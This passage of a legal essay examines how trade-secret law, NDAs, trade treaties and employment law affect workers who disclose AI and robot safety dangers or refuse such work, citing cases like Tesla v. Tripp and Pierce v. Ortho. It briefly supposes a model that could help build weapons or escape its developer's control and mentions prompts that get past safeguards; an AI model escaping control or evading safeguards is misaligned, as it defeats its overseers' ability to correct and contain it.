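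Graves and Katyal concede that balancing tests are risky, because powerful companies can push for the outcomes they want when the rules are imprecise. They still prefer having a test, since trade-secret law does not generally require judges to consider the public interest.

Varadarajan has since become less optimistic about general solutions. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (2025), Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan argue that it is often impossible to tell whether a secret is harmful without first revealing it. A judge cannot know whether a sentencing algorithm is biased, or whether a fracking chemical is toxic, until someone has examined it. They conclude that the usual legal tools will do little to separate harmful secrets from useful ones, and that limits designed for particular situations are the most realistic option for now. In 2014 Varadarajan had criticised that piecemeal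 approach for lacking coherence and missing unforeseen cases.

A whistleblower can partly overcome this paradox because she has already seen the information, but the judge and the public have to decide whether to believe her without having seen it. A confidential report lets an official examine the evidence before anyone else does, which is a good reason to improve confidential reporting even if legislators also create a broader defence.

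### Learning from the #MeToo laws

After the #MeToo movement drew attention to sexual harassment in 2017, it became clear that NDAs had helped some alleged harassers continue their careers. Some states responded by limiting NDAs, and economists have looked for the effects of those limits in Glassdoor reviews. Some states also limited compulsory private arbitration, and other state laws protect employees' right to discuss their pay.

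Graves and Katyal use these laws as a model for narrow statutes on other subjects. Legislators would choose a type of information and either require companies to publish it or expressly permit people to share it. Graves and Katyal suggest covering workplace injuries, the diversity of a company's staff, and technology that prosecutors use in criminal cases or governments use to make decisions. Such a statute could block both trade-secret and contract claims, because it would give people a right to disclose the information however the company labelled it.

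They do not propose such a statute for AI safety, but a state could write one. It could provide that no contract or trade-secret claim may stop a worker from revealing that a robot has injured someone, or that a company released an AI model that had failed the company's own safety test. The worker would know before speaking whether the statute covered her information, without having to guess how a judge would weigh it.

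The list would be harder to write for AI dangers than it was for harassment. Most people can recognise an allegation of harassment, and publishing one does not teach anyone how to harass someone. People disagree about which AI test results show a real danger, and the details of some results could help an attacker. A statute could protect disclosure of the fact that a model failed and leave the attack instructions confidential.

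Narrow laws also have political weaknesses, which Graves and Katyal illustrate with limits on non-compete agreements. In 2016, Utah limited these agreements to one year, which was probably already the most common length. The supposed reform therefore approved the usual practice. A weak law on AI disclosures could likewise approve existing secrecy if it listed only catastrophes and implied that companies may keep everything else secret. State laws apply only locally, but Graves and Katyal reply that they may be easier to pass than a federal statute, and that similar laws in enough states would cover much of the population.

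### Do trade treaties allow a public-interest exception?

Countries that want to excuse more disclosures also have to respect their trade commitments. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and sets minimum standards that members can enforce against each other. Burcu Kilic, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argues in *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024) that these standards leave room for a public-interest exception. She is concerned that AI companies use trade secrecy to keep regulators, researchers and the public from examining their algorithms and training data.

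Article 39 of TRIPS requires members to let people protect secret information against disclosure, acquisition or use "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". During the negotiations the United States wanted the treaty to recognise trade secrets as property, but other countries resisted. The final text does not use the term "trade secret" or refer to an owner, and it treats misuse of the information as a form of unfair competition. Kilic infers that governments have considerable freedom to decide how far the protection goes. She also relies on Article 8, which allows measures to protect public health and promote the public interest in vital sectors.

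The treaty contains two obstacles to her argument. Measures under Article 8 must be "consistent with the provisions of this Agreement", so they cannot simply override Article 39. A footnote to Article 39 also lists breach of contract and breach of confidence among dishonest practices, and a whistleblower who ignores her NDA may have committed both.

A government could answer that Article 39 deals with unfair competition, and that an engineer who warns a regulator is not competing with anyone. It could add that national law decides when a duty of confidence exists. These are good arguments for excusing a confidential report or a short public warning. They would be much weaker for a law that let workers publish a model's weights, because every competitor could then use them.

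A separate paragraph of Article 39 lets governments disclose data "where necessary to protect the public", but it covers only test data that companies submit to get approval for new drugs and agricultural chemicals, not AI or robot tests. A supporter of Kilic's view could cite the paragraph as proof that negotiators accepted safety as a reason for disclosure. An opponent could reply that negotiators would have written a similar exception for other trade secrets if they had wanted one.

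Newer trade agreements may allow fewer exceptions. Kilic writes that several agreements since the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2015 have protected source code and algorithms with only minimal exceptions. She thinks the exceptions in the 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada are already out of date. She wants each country to settle its exceptions in national law first, so that negotiators can write treaties to match.

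Kilic recommends that the United States adopt exceptions like those in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. American judges can already consider the public interest, but no statute lists the interests they should weigh. A list might include press freedom, regulatory oversight, privacy, the rights of trade unions and employees' freedom to change jobs. She finds support in a 1919 Supreme Court case about a state law that required syrup makers to label their ingredients. The Court held that a manufacturer has "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information".

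That case shows that a state can order a company to reveal a secret, which is different from letting an employee reveal it on her own initiative. Kilic also acknowledges that the European exceptions are ambiguous and that EU countries have implemented them differently. Copying the exceptions would give American workers a broader defence, but its meaning would be disputed, as it is in Europe.

Kilic also suggests that courts could make companies explain how an AI system reaches its decisions without revealing its internal workings. This might help someone who was denied a benefit by an algorithm, but it would help a safety engineer less, because the engineer's complaint may be that managers ignored a test result.

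### Which proposals address AI safety, robots and refusal?

The proposals differ in what they would change and in how closely they deal with AI.

| Proposal | What it would change | Technology it addresses | Would it defeat an NDA claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves and Katyal: no secrecy without competitive value | How courts apply the definition of a secret | Mostly workplace and environmental data, and government software | No |
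| Katyal: reporting biased algorithms | How workers use the existing immunity | AI that discriminates or invades privacy | No |
| Varadarajan: fair use | Adds a balancing defence | Chemicals, medical devices and software | Not by itself |
| Graves and Katyal: statutory clause | Adds a balancing test | Any | Not by itself |
| Graves and Katyal: laws modelled on #MeToo | Contracts and rights to disclose | Whatever the legislature lists | Yes, if the law says so |
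| Kilic: public-interest exceptions | Adds exceptions in national law | AI in general, especially its transparency | Not by itself |

Katyal and Kilic address AI most directly, but they focus mainly on bias, privacy and accountability. Neither proposes a rule for a worker who fears that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Katyal mentions a 2018 white paper by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, which recommended research on whether whistleblower protection could help prevent the misuse of AI. None of the proposals is specifically about robots, but a fair-use defence or a narrower definition of a secret would apply to a robot's test results as it would to any other product's.

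None of these proposals protects conscientious objectors either, because they excuse only disclosures. They could, however, help an objector explain her decision. For example, under Graves and Katyal's reading of the definition of a trade secret, an employer that skipped a safety review would struggle to claim that fact as a trade secret. The employer could still dismiss her for refusing the work.

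## Should the law protect disclosure to the press or the public?

Varadarajan's fair-use defence and some of the other scholarly proposals would excuse a worker who takes a warning to a newspaper. American legislators have been more cautious, leaving journalists off the list of people who may receive a protected report under SB 53, the AI WPA and the federal trade-secret immunity. Supporters of a wider rule say that official channels sometimes fail, while opponents reply that published information cannot be made secret again.

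### What going to the press cost Martin Tripp

A law that protected disclosure to the press only after internal reporting had failed would require judges to decide whether it had failed. Martin Tripp, the technician who sent Tesla's scrap figures to *Business Insider* in 2018, had complained to his employer first. Musk answered at least one of his emails, writing that cutting scrap from one stage of production to under 1% "needs to be a hardcore goal", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada. Tripp could argue that complaining internally had failed because he still thought the scrap levels were too high, while Tesla could argue that its chief executive had listened.

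Tripp forwarded spreadsheets to his personal email, took photographs inside the factory and ran his own queries on Tesla's production software. He asked reporters to keep him anonymous, but Tesla's investigators used the contents of the articles to look for the source and interviewed him ten days after the first one appeared. He denied being the source, then admitted it and said he had known he was not allowed to share the information.

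That admission hurt him in court. In September 2020 Judge Miranda Du ruled that a jury could find he had acted with malice, which in Nevada includes a conscious disregard for someone else's rights. He had signed confidentiality agreements, knew he was breaking them and had tried to get other employees to talk to the reporter. If a jury did find malice, Tesla could win punitive damages.

Tripp had countersued for defamation. On the day Tesla filed its suit, someone claiming to be a friend of Tripp's phoned the company's call centre and warned that he was volatile and heavily armed. Tesla told journalists about the call. The police found Tripp in Reno that evening and decided he was not a threat, but Tesla's communications staff kept sending the story to reporters for two more days.

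Du dismissed the counterclaim. She reasoned that Tesla's production problems were a public controversy that mattered to investors and customers, and that Tripp had become a public figure by joining it. The public importance of his information counted against him because, as a public figure, he had to prove that Tesla knew its statements were false or did not care whether they were true. She found that he could not, and that the statements were substantially true anyway, since Tesla had received the call.

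Tripp settled two months later. *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud* (Chiem, 2020) reports that he received nothing on his counterclaims and that, besides paying Tesla, he agreed to destroy his Tesla documents and accepted a court order not to discuss his employment there. That order covers far more than trade secrets, and seems to stop him from repeating his allegation about smoking batteries. By then he was representing himself. An investment firm that was betting against Tesla's shares had funded his counterclaims, so Tesla could easily have questioned his motives at a trial.

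Burnson writes that Tripp admitted violating trade-secret law, but Chiem reports that Tripp only agreed not to contest the claim. Tripp also contacted the SEC, according to Keever (2020). The federal immunity could have covered a confidential report to the SEC.

### Why a worker might need the press

An official who receives a confidential warning may have no power to act on it, especially if the company has broken no law. Publicity can still persuade customers to stop buying a product, investors to ask questions or legislators to change the law. Employers can answer that elected governments should decide which products are too dangerous to sell, and that one employee should not pressure a company that is acting legally. But legislators can't make that decision unless they know about the danger.

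The official may also lack the expertise to understand the warning. Bullock and Arnold think it unrealistic to expect agencies to keep pace with AI, and note that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks. They use this to argue for protecting reports to the government. The same problem gives a worker a reason to want outside researchers to see her evidence, in case the agency does not recognise its importance.

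A newspaper reporter will usually know even less than the agency, though a reporter can ask several independent experts. Ganz and Koch would instead require agencies that receive AI reports to have their own experts or ready access to them. That is probably better in the long term, but it does not help a worker whose company plans to release a model before the agency has hired anyone.

Imminent danger is the most persuasive reason for going public, but also the easiest to exaggerate. If a company is about to publish a model's weights, a warning can prevent the release only if it arrives beforehand. A regulator with the power to seek an emergency court order could stop the release more reliably than a newspaper. If no regulator has that power, publicity may be the only pressure that works in time.

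Gitau and colleagues also suggest that protected public disclosure could replace some burdensome rules on risk management, because companies could innovate freely and their staff could alert the public if a danger appeared. This argument might appeal to people who dislike regulation, but it seems too hopeful. Public disclosure relies on someone noticing the danger and being willing to risk a career over it, whereas a compulsory safety test does not.

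### What publication can damage

Publishing a trade secret destroys it by revealing it to competitors, while showing it to an official does not. A court can award damages later, but they do not restore the secrecy. This is a strong objection to publishing source code, model weights or training methods, but a much weaker one to publishing a robot's failure rate.

Publication can also help attackers. If an evaluator publishes the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, readers can try them. Even if she leaves them out, criminals can learn which product to use from a statement that a model can plan cyberattacks. This risk is smaller before release, when criminals cannot get the model. After release, the public needs the warning more, but attackers can also make more use of it.

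The third objection is that a worker's mistake is harder to correct once the press has reported it. If she misreads a test and tells a regulator, officials can check the result and close the file, but a newspaper's later correction may not reach everyone who read the story. Tesla regarded Tripp as a worker who had leaked mistaken claims to the press.

The measurable harm in his case was small. Tesla's share price fell only briefly, by 20 cents after one article and 78 cents after the other. But Tesla was famous, and its communications staff could answer the story at once. A start-up with a single product might not survive a false report that its robot injures children. Requiring the worker to have a reasonable belief would discourage careless accusations, though it would not undo the harm from a reasonable mistake.

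### Is protection for public disclosure new to American law?

Groups that want stronger protection for AI whistleblowers disagree about whether it should cover disclosure to the press. The AI WPA protects reports of danger only if they are made to government officials or people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold approve of this limit because a broader law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

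In their July 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent or grave dangers and of unaddressed wrongdoing, but they decline to recommend this protection because it is "unprecedented in the US". Gitau and three colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, also call such protection unprecedented in their analysis of the AI WPA, published the same month, but they recommend it. They argue that the law should reflect AI developers' own description of the technology as unprecedented and high-risk. They also object that the bill leaves workers to choose between official channels that may not work and public disclosure without protection.

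The two documents' shared premise is too broad. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, protects "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without limiting who may receive it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cancel marshals' overnight missions.

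The federal protection has exceptions for classified information and for disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. One criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority. A government engineer who tested a manufacturer's robot might therefore be protected for telling a newspaper that the robot was dangerous, but not for publishing its design.

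Colorado offers a precedent for protecting private-sector workers who disclose hazards to the public. Since 2022, its law has protected workers who in good faith raise a reasonable concern about a significant threat to health or safety at work, whether to their employer, a government agency or the public. Employers also may not require workers to sign agreements that prevent them from disclosing such hazards. An engineer in Colorado could tell a newspaper that her colleagues work too close to a powerful robot. But the law would not protect her if she warned that the same robot could injure customers at home. And because it deals with retaliation, her employer might still be able to sue her over trade secrets.

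Ganz and Koch would be right about many other statutes. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the main law protecting corporate-fraud whistleblowers did not cover two auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper, because the law lists the permitted recipients and the press is not among them. A general right to publish an employer's trade secrets would be new in the United States, but protection for warning the public about a danger already exists.

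### What the First Amendment adds

The First Amendment limits the power of the government, including the courts, to restrict speech and the press. Judges are especially reluctant to impose a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked.

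A federal judge in Michigan applied the same principle to trade secrets in *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999). Robert Lane, a student, ran a website about Ford, and anonymous sources sent him company documents. He published material about quality problems with a Mustang engine and about Ford's plans for fuel economy and emissions. When Ford said it would sue, he posted about forty more documents. Judge Nancy Edmunds found substantial evidence that Lane had violated Michigan's trade-secret law, but she would not order him to stop publishing, because Ford's commercial interest could not justify a prior restraint. Ford did not appeal, according to the press-freedom group RCFP.

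The ruling gave little protection to the people who had sent Lane the documents. Edmunds applied it "in the absence of a confidentiality agreement or fiduciary duty between the parties", but Ford's employees had a duty of confidentiality. She also distinguished between the earlier documents, which addressed matters of public concern, and the later ones, which seemed more useful to Ford's competitors.

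California's highest court gave that distinction more weight in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program that could decrypt DVD films. The court assumed that the program revealed trade secrets, that its creator had obtained them improperly and that Bunner had reason to know this. On those assumptions, it held that the First Amendment allowed a judge to forbid him to post the program. The code was highly technical and added nothing to the public debate about copying films, which Bunner could join without publishing it.

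By the same reasoning, a California judge could probably bar a website from publishing a model's source code. An order against reporting that the model had failed a safety test would be much harder to justify, because the failure itself is the matter of public concern.

*Bunner* has limits as a precedent. The court called its own decision "quite limited" because it depended on the assumption that the trade-secret claim would probably succeed (Stanford CIS, 2003). A lower court then examined the claim and struck down the injunction because the program had spread so widely before the lawsuit that it was no longer secret (Murthy, 2006, *Public Concern*).

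Murthy thinks *Bunner* leaves room for a "newsworthy public concern" exception. Under this exception, judges would not grant a preliminary injunction against a publisher who took no part in obtaining the secret improperly, if the information was newsworthy and affected people's health, safety or welfare. Public curiosity would not be enough. A trial judge had remarked that "an interested public is not the same as public interest" in a case about leaked plans for an Apple product.

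Courts can also punish a publication afterwards, but the Supreme Court limited that power in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). A radio commentator had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call in which two teachers' union officials discussed a pay dispute and one of them talked about blowing off people's front porches. The commentator had reason to know that the recording was illegal, but the Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because the call concerned a public issue and he had played no part in recording it.

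A worker who leaks a test log is more like the person who made the recording than like the publisher, because she breaks a duty herself. The Court also did not decide whether its reasoning would protect even a publisher if the information was a trade secret.

Murthy points to another difference between employees and publishers. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement gives up part of her freedom to speak, and courts can enforce that promise. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. A newspaper has usually made no such promise to the company, so it may be able to print a story safely while its source faces financial ruin. In the *Business Insider* case, Tesla's lawsuit named only Tripp.

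### Rules that would allow some publication

Legislators could protect some public disclosures without protecting all of them. Under the amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose, a worker could go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within "a reasonable period". She could skip the earlier report if she reasonably believed that

- the danger to public health or safety was imminent and serious, or
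- reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal resembles the British and European conditions for public disclosure. It excludes classified information, so it would do little to protect many workers on military robots.

Its wording should be tighter. A worker can make the earlier report through "internal or external channels", so she could tell only her manager, wait, and then call a newspaper without contacting a regulator. If an agency has authority over the danger, it would be reasonable to require her to report to the agency too. The exception for retaliation may also be too broad. Most of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study suffered retaliation, so almost any worker could claim to expect it. The law could require a specific reason for expecting it, such as a threat from a manager.

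A fixed waiting period would spare the worker from guessing how long a "reasonable period" lasts. Many software-security researchers already give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. For AI and robots, the law might set the period at perhaps 30 days after a report to an official, or less if the company plans to release the product sooner. Officials may need longer to understand a complicated test log, so the law could let them extend the period once if they tell the worker what they are doing.

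The law could also limit what a worker may publish. A rule based on the distinction in *Bunner* would let her publish a robot's failure rate but not its code. This would protect most of what competitors and attackers want.

It would also make the warning easier to deny, since the company could call her a liar and she could not publish the log. She could give the log to an official in confidence, and a journalist could then ask the agency whether it was investigating. But agencies often refuse to comment, and if the danger breaks no law, the federal immunity would not cover her disclosure of the log.

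The most modest rule would protect only the publication of facts that are not trade secrets. It would stop employers from using NDAs to hide a danger, without changing trade-secret law. A worker could reveal, for example, that her company had skipped a safety test. But it is hard to know which facts are trade secrets. Tripp could not have been sure about Tesla's scrap figures, and more than two years of litigation did not settle the question. If companies had to identify their secrets precisely at the start of a lawsuit, as Graves and Katyal want, weak claims would at least end sooner.

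Even if the AI WPA covered public disclosure, it would still not expressly stop employers from suing over trade secrets. Ganz and Koch's guide offers a remedy, immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, although they do not apply it to the press. Congress could combine that immunity with the conditions that Gitau and colleagues propose and limit it to a description of the danger, so that a worker who also published the source code would still be liable for publishing the code.

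## Is a worker protected for refusing to build a system?

An engineer who turns down an assignment without explaining why breaks no duty of secrecy, because she has revealed nothing. But she could lose her job, since most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason.

Secrecy becomes a problem when a worker explains why she refused. Suppose her company asks her to train a vision model that picks targets for armed drones. The project is lawful, and she refuses. If she says only that she doesn't want to build weapons, she gives away almost nothing, though saying so publicly about her employer may break a non-disparagement clause. Saying that the model mistakes farm tools for rifles is more persuasive but much riskier, because it reveals how the model performs.

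The risk also depends on whom she tells. Telling colleagues who don't work on the project can break the company's rules on access, even though the information stays inside the company. The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to a union official, but Article 5(c) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive excuses workers who disclose a secret to their representatives, if the representatives need it to do their job. A new employer will ask why she left, and if it is a competitor, it could use a detailed answer to avoid the first company's mistakes. If the project is classified, giving a detailed explanation to anyone without clearance may be a crime.

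### Refusing to break the law

Courts in many American states let a worker sue if her employer fired her for refusing to do something illegal. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's highest court allowed a claim by a man who said he was fired for refusing to join a price-fixing scheme. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code now also protects such refusals. Some states have been less willing to allow these claims. An Alabama court gave no remedy to a hospital worker who said her employer had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

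An engineer could use this kind of rule if her manager told her to delete a failed test from a report that the law requires. It would not help the engineer who objects to the drone project, because nobody has asked her to break a law. Someone who objects to a surveillance project is more likely to find a violation. For example, Illinois generally requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces, so an engineer there could refuse to build a system that scans shoppers' faces without their consent.

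The AI WPA does not protect refusals. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add protection for workers who disobey orders they reasonably believe would require them to violate federal law or a state AI law. Federal employees already have a similar right. The amendment would protect an engineer who made a reasonable mistake about the law, but not one who knew the project was legal and refused on moral grounds.

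### Professional ethics and *Pierce v. Ortho*

Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. The only contract she had signed was a secrecy agreement. In 1975 her team was developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

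Pierce said that continuing her work would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned, believing that the company was demoting her, and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court created a new right for workers, under which an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". A court can find such a mandate in legislation, regulations, earlier judgments and sometimes a professional code of ethics. A worker's personal morals are not enough, and the majority wrote that someone who refuses for reasons of conscience should recognise that other people "might heed a different call". It ruled that the new right did not protect Pierce.

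Pierce had called saccharin controversial, not dangerous. Ortho also could not test the drug on people without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so her work could not yet have hurt anyone. The majority thought the oath's promise to do no harm was too general to forbid laboratory research.

Justice Pashman, dissenting in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, pointed to more specific codes, such as the Declaration of Helsinki, under which doctors should not take part in research on human subjects unless they are satisfied that its hazards are predictable. He wanted a trial at which Pierce could rely on these codes. He also asked whether she had to wait until the first infant was about to receive a dose.

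Under *Pierce*, the engineer who refuses the drone project would almost certainly lose. Software engineers have codes of ethics too, but those codes are broad. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, tells its members to avoid harm, which is about as general as the Hippocratic oath.

An engineer who refuses to work on an unsafe AI model has a slightly better argument than Pierce had. The majority relied heavily on the fact that a government agency would examine the drug before any patient took it. American law generally does not require an agency to approve an AI model before release, so the model might already be in use before a regulator examined it.

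### New Jersey's protection for objectors

New Jersey's legislature went further than *Pierce* in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA). According to the official notice from the State of New Jersey, the act protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that she reasonably believes

- violates a law or regulation
- is fraudulent or criminal, or
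- is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

The last category comes closest to covering a lawful danger, and Myron Mehlman's case shows how broadly it can apply. Mehlman was director of toxicology at the oil company Mobil. In September 1989 he told managers at its Japanese subsidiary that their petrol contained too much benzene, a poisonous chemical. By Mehlman's account, one manager had put the level at 5.7 or 5.8% and said reducing it would cost several hundred million dollars. "You reduce it or do not sell it," Mehlman replied. Mobil suspended him from his laboratory as soon as he got home and dismissed him within weeks. It accused him of a conflict of interest over his wife's publishing company, and its managers denied knowing what he had said in Japan.

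A jury awarded Mehlman almost $7 million, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). CEPA covered him even though the danger was to people in Japan. The court found a clear mandate of public policy partly in a Japanese petroleum industry guideline, because in practice it worked much like a government rule. Mehlman did not have to know which source of policy Mobil was violating, as long as he reasonably believed that the petrol was harmful and that selling it was incompatible with some recognised policy.

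James Hitesman, a nurse at a New Jersey nursing home, had less success. He worried that an infection was spreading among the patients and complained to managers, then to local, county and state health officials. When he saw no result, he gave a television station partly redacted logs from his shifts, and the home fired him for breaching its confidentiality policy. The jury found for Hitesman but awarded no damages, and the appeal courts overturned the verdict. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), the majority held that he had to identify a standard that governed his *employer's* conduct. The nurses' code of ethics, the home's employee handbook and its statement of patients' rights set no such standard for controlling infections.

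*Mehlman* would help the drone engineer a little, because it would not matter that the people at risk lived abroad. But her claim would probably fail under *Hitesman*, because she would need a law or binding standard that restricts what her company is doing. The Pentagon's policy requiring human judgment over the use of autonomous weapons governs the military, not her company. If her company had published principles promising not to build weapons, a court could find them insufficient, like the nursing home's handbook.

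CEPA is more useful to someone like Robert Gruendel, the robot safety engineer. He could cite workplace-safety rules that bind his employer. It would not matter that raising such problems was his job, because New Jersey judges ruled in *Lippman v. Ethicon* that CEPA also protects employees with such duties. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, warned its clients that the ruling covers staff in "watchdog" roles.

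The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, CHAPTER 98* (1997) also changed the act to let licensed and certified health workers object to poor patient care. A similar clause could let engineers object to releasing a system without adequate testing, though someone would first have to define adequate testing.

### Refusing dangerous work

A federal safety rule lets American employees refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. There must be no time to get an inspector, and the employees must, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to walk on a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died.

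The rule covers only danger to workers, so an engineer could use it to refuse to stand next to a robot that might fracture her skull, but not to refuse to work on a robot that might injure customers or a drone that might kill strangers.

British law is broader. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" can include the public. An engineer who refused to approve a faulty household robot the day before it went on sale could make the same argument. The drone engineer could try it too, but the danger is hard to call imminent if the weapon is years from use.

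### Religious and philosophical objections

American law gives religious objectors a stronger claim than secular ones. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires most employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. For decades, many courts treated anything more than a trivial cost as undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court ruled that the burden must be substantial in the context of the employer's business.

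After *Groff*, a Quaker engineer at a company with hundreds of other projects would have a good claim to a transfer. At a start-up that makes only targeting software, she would probably lose, because there is no other work to give her. An atheist can also qualify if she holds her moral beliefs as strongly as people hold traditional religious ones. A lifelong pacifist might succeed, but a court would probably treat an objection to one government's policies as political.

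An earlier case suggests that judges should not look too closely at where a religious objector draws the line. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at a foundry when it moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He said he would be willing to help make steel that might end up in weapons. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, and that it was not for judges to call his line unreasonable. An engineer could draw a similar line between training a general-purpose model and adapting it to choose targets. However, the ruling only entitled Thomas to benefits and did not give him his job back.

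In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), which concerned an employee's belief about climate change. A belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty aspect of human life and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information now available. Pacifism should meet this test, but "This model isn't reliable enough for warfare" sounds like an opinion that better test results could change. The objections that draw most on technical knowledge may therefore have the least protection.

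Even a protected belief does not guarantee a transfer, because British employers have no separate duty to accommodate beliefs. The engineer would have to argue that requiring everyone to work on the project puts people with her belief at a disadvantage. The company could reply that the requirement was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That reply would be convincing if she was the only person who could do the work, but much less so if twenty colleagues were willing to do it.

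German law is closer to what a secular objector needs. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard a case about drug-company doctors who had refused to work on a nausea treatment because it might be used to keep soldiers fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take an employee's serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work, but could still dismiss her if it had no other work for her. Under this rule, the drone engineer would have a good chance of a transfer without having to show that the project was illegal or that her objection was religious.

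### What objectors have done, and what they revealed

Technology workers have had more success by objecting in groups than by going to court. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The letter reached *The New York Times*, and some employees resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed the weapons pledge from those principles in February 2025.

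Another group at Google refused to do the work. In *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*, Poulson (2019) recounts that engineers declined to build "air gap" technology, which federal security rules required and which isolates a computer system from other networks. Without the necessary certifications, and with Maven cancelled, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The engineers did not have to reveal anything for their refusal to have this effect.

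In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, an employee of the image-recognition company Clarifai, sent a letter to its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, and all its staff asking who the customers were and whether anyone checked how they used the technology. According to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, Zeiler told a staff meeting a week later that the technology would probably end up in autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan quit the next day and later described the meeting to a reporter. Zeiler did not dispute her account. He argued that the technology would save soldiers' lives and reduce civilian casualties, and that China was already building such weapons.

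In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, accusing them of breaking its data-security rules. Federal labour officials later alleged that some of the company's dismissals that year were illegal. In April 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel.

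The issue returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking their companies to keep similar limits on domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. They expressed an opinion about a dispute already in the news, so a trade-secret claim against them would have had almost no basis. OpenAI nevertheless announced a deal with the Pentagon within days.

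In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject a similar deal, but Google signed it. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose", including weapons targeting. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped work the day after the announcement by using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

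Liguori had been working on routing electricity more efficiently and had no weapons assignment to refuse, so a right to turn down particular projects would not have addressed her objection to the company as a whole. After leaving, she told reporters that a manager had stopped her from raising Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and that links she posted to articles about it were deleted if they contained the word "genocide". A competitor could not use any of this, but she had signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. She told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different".

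In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Like OpenAI's 2024 promise, this is a company decision, not a legal right. It also covers criticism, so it may not protect a former employee who supports her criticism with confidential facts.

The engineers who quit over safety in 2026 also revealed little. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*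 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, a reply that arguably revealed more about the company than the accusation did.

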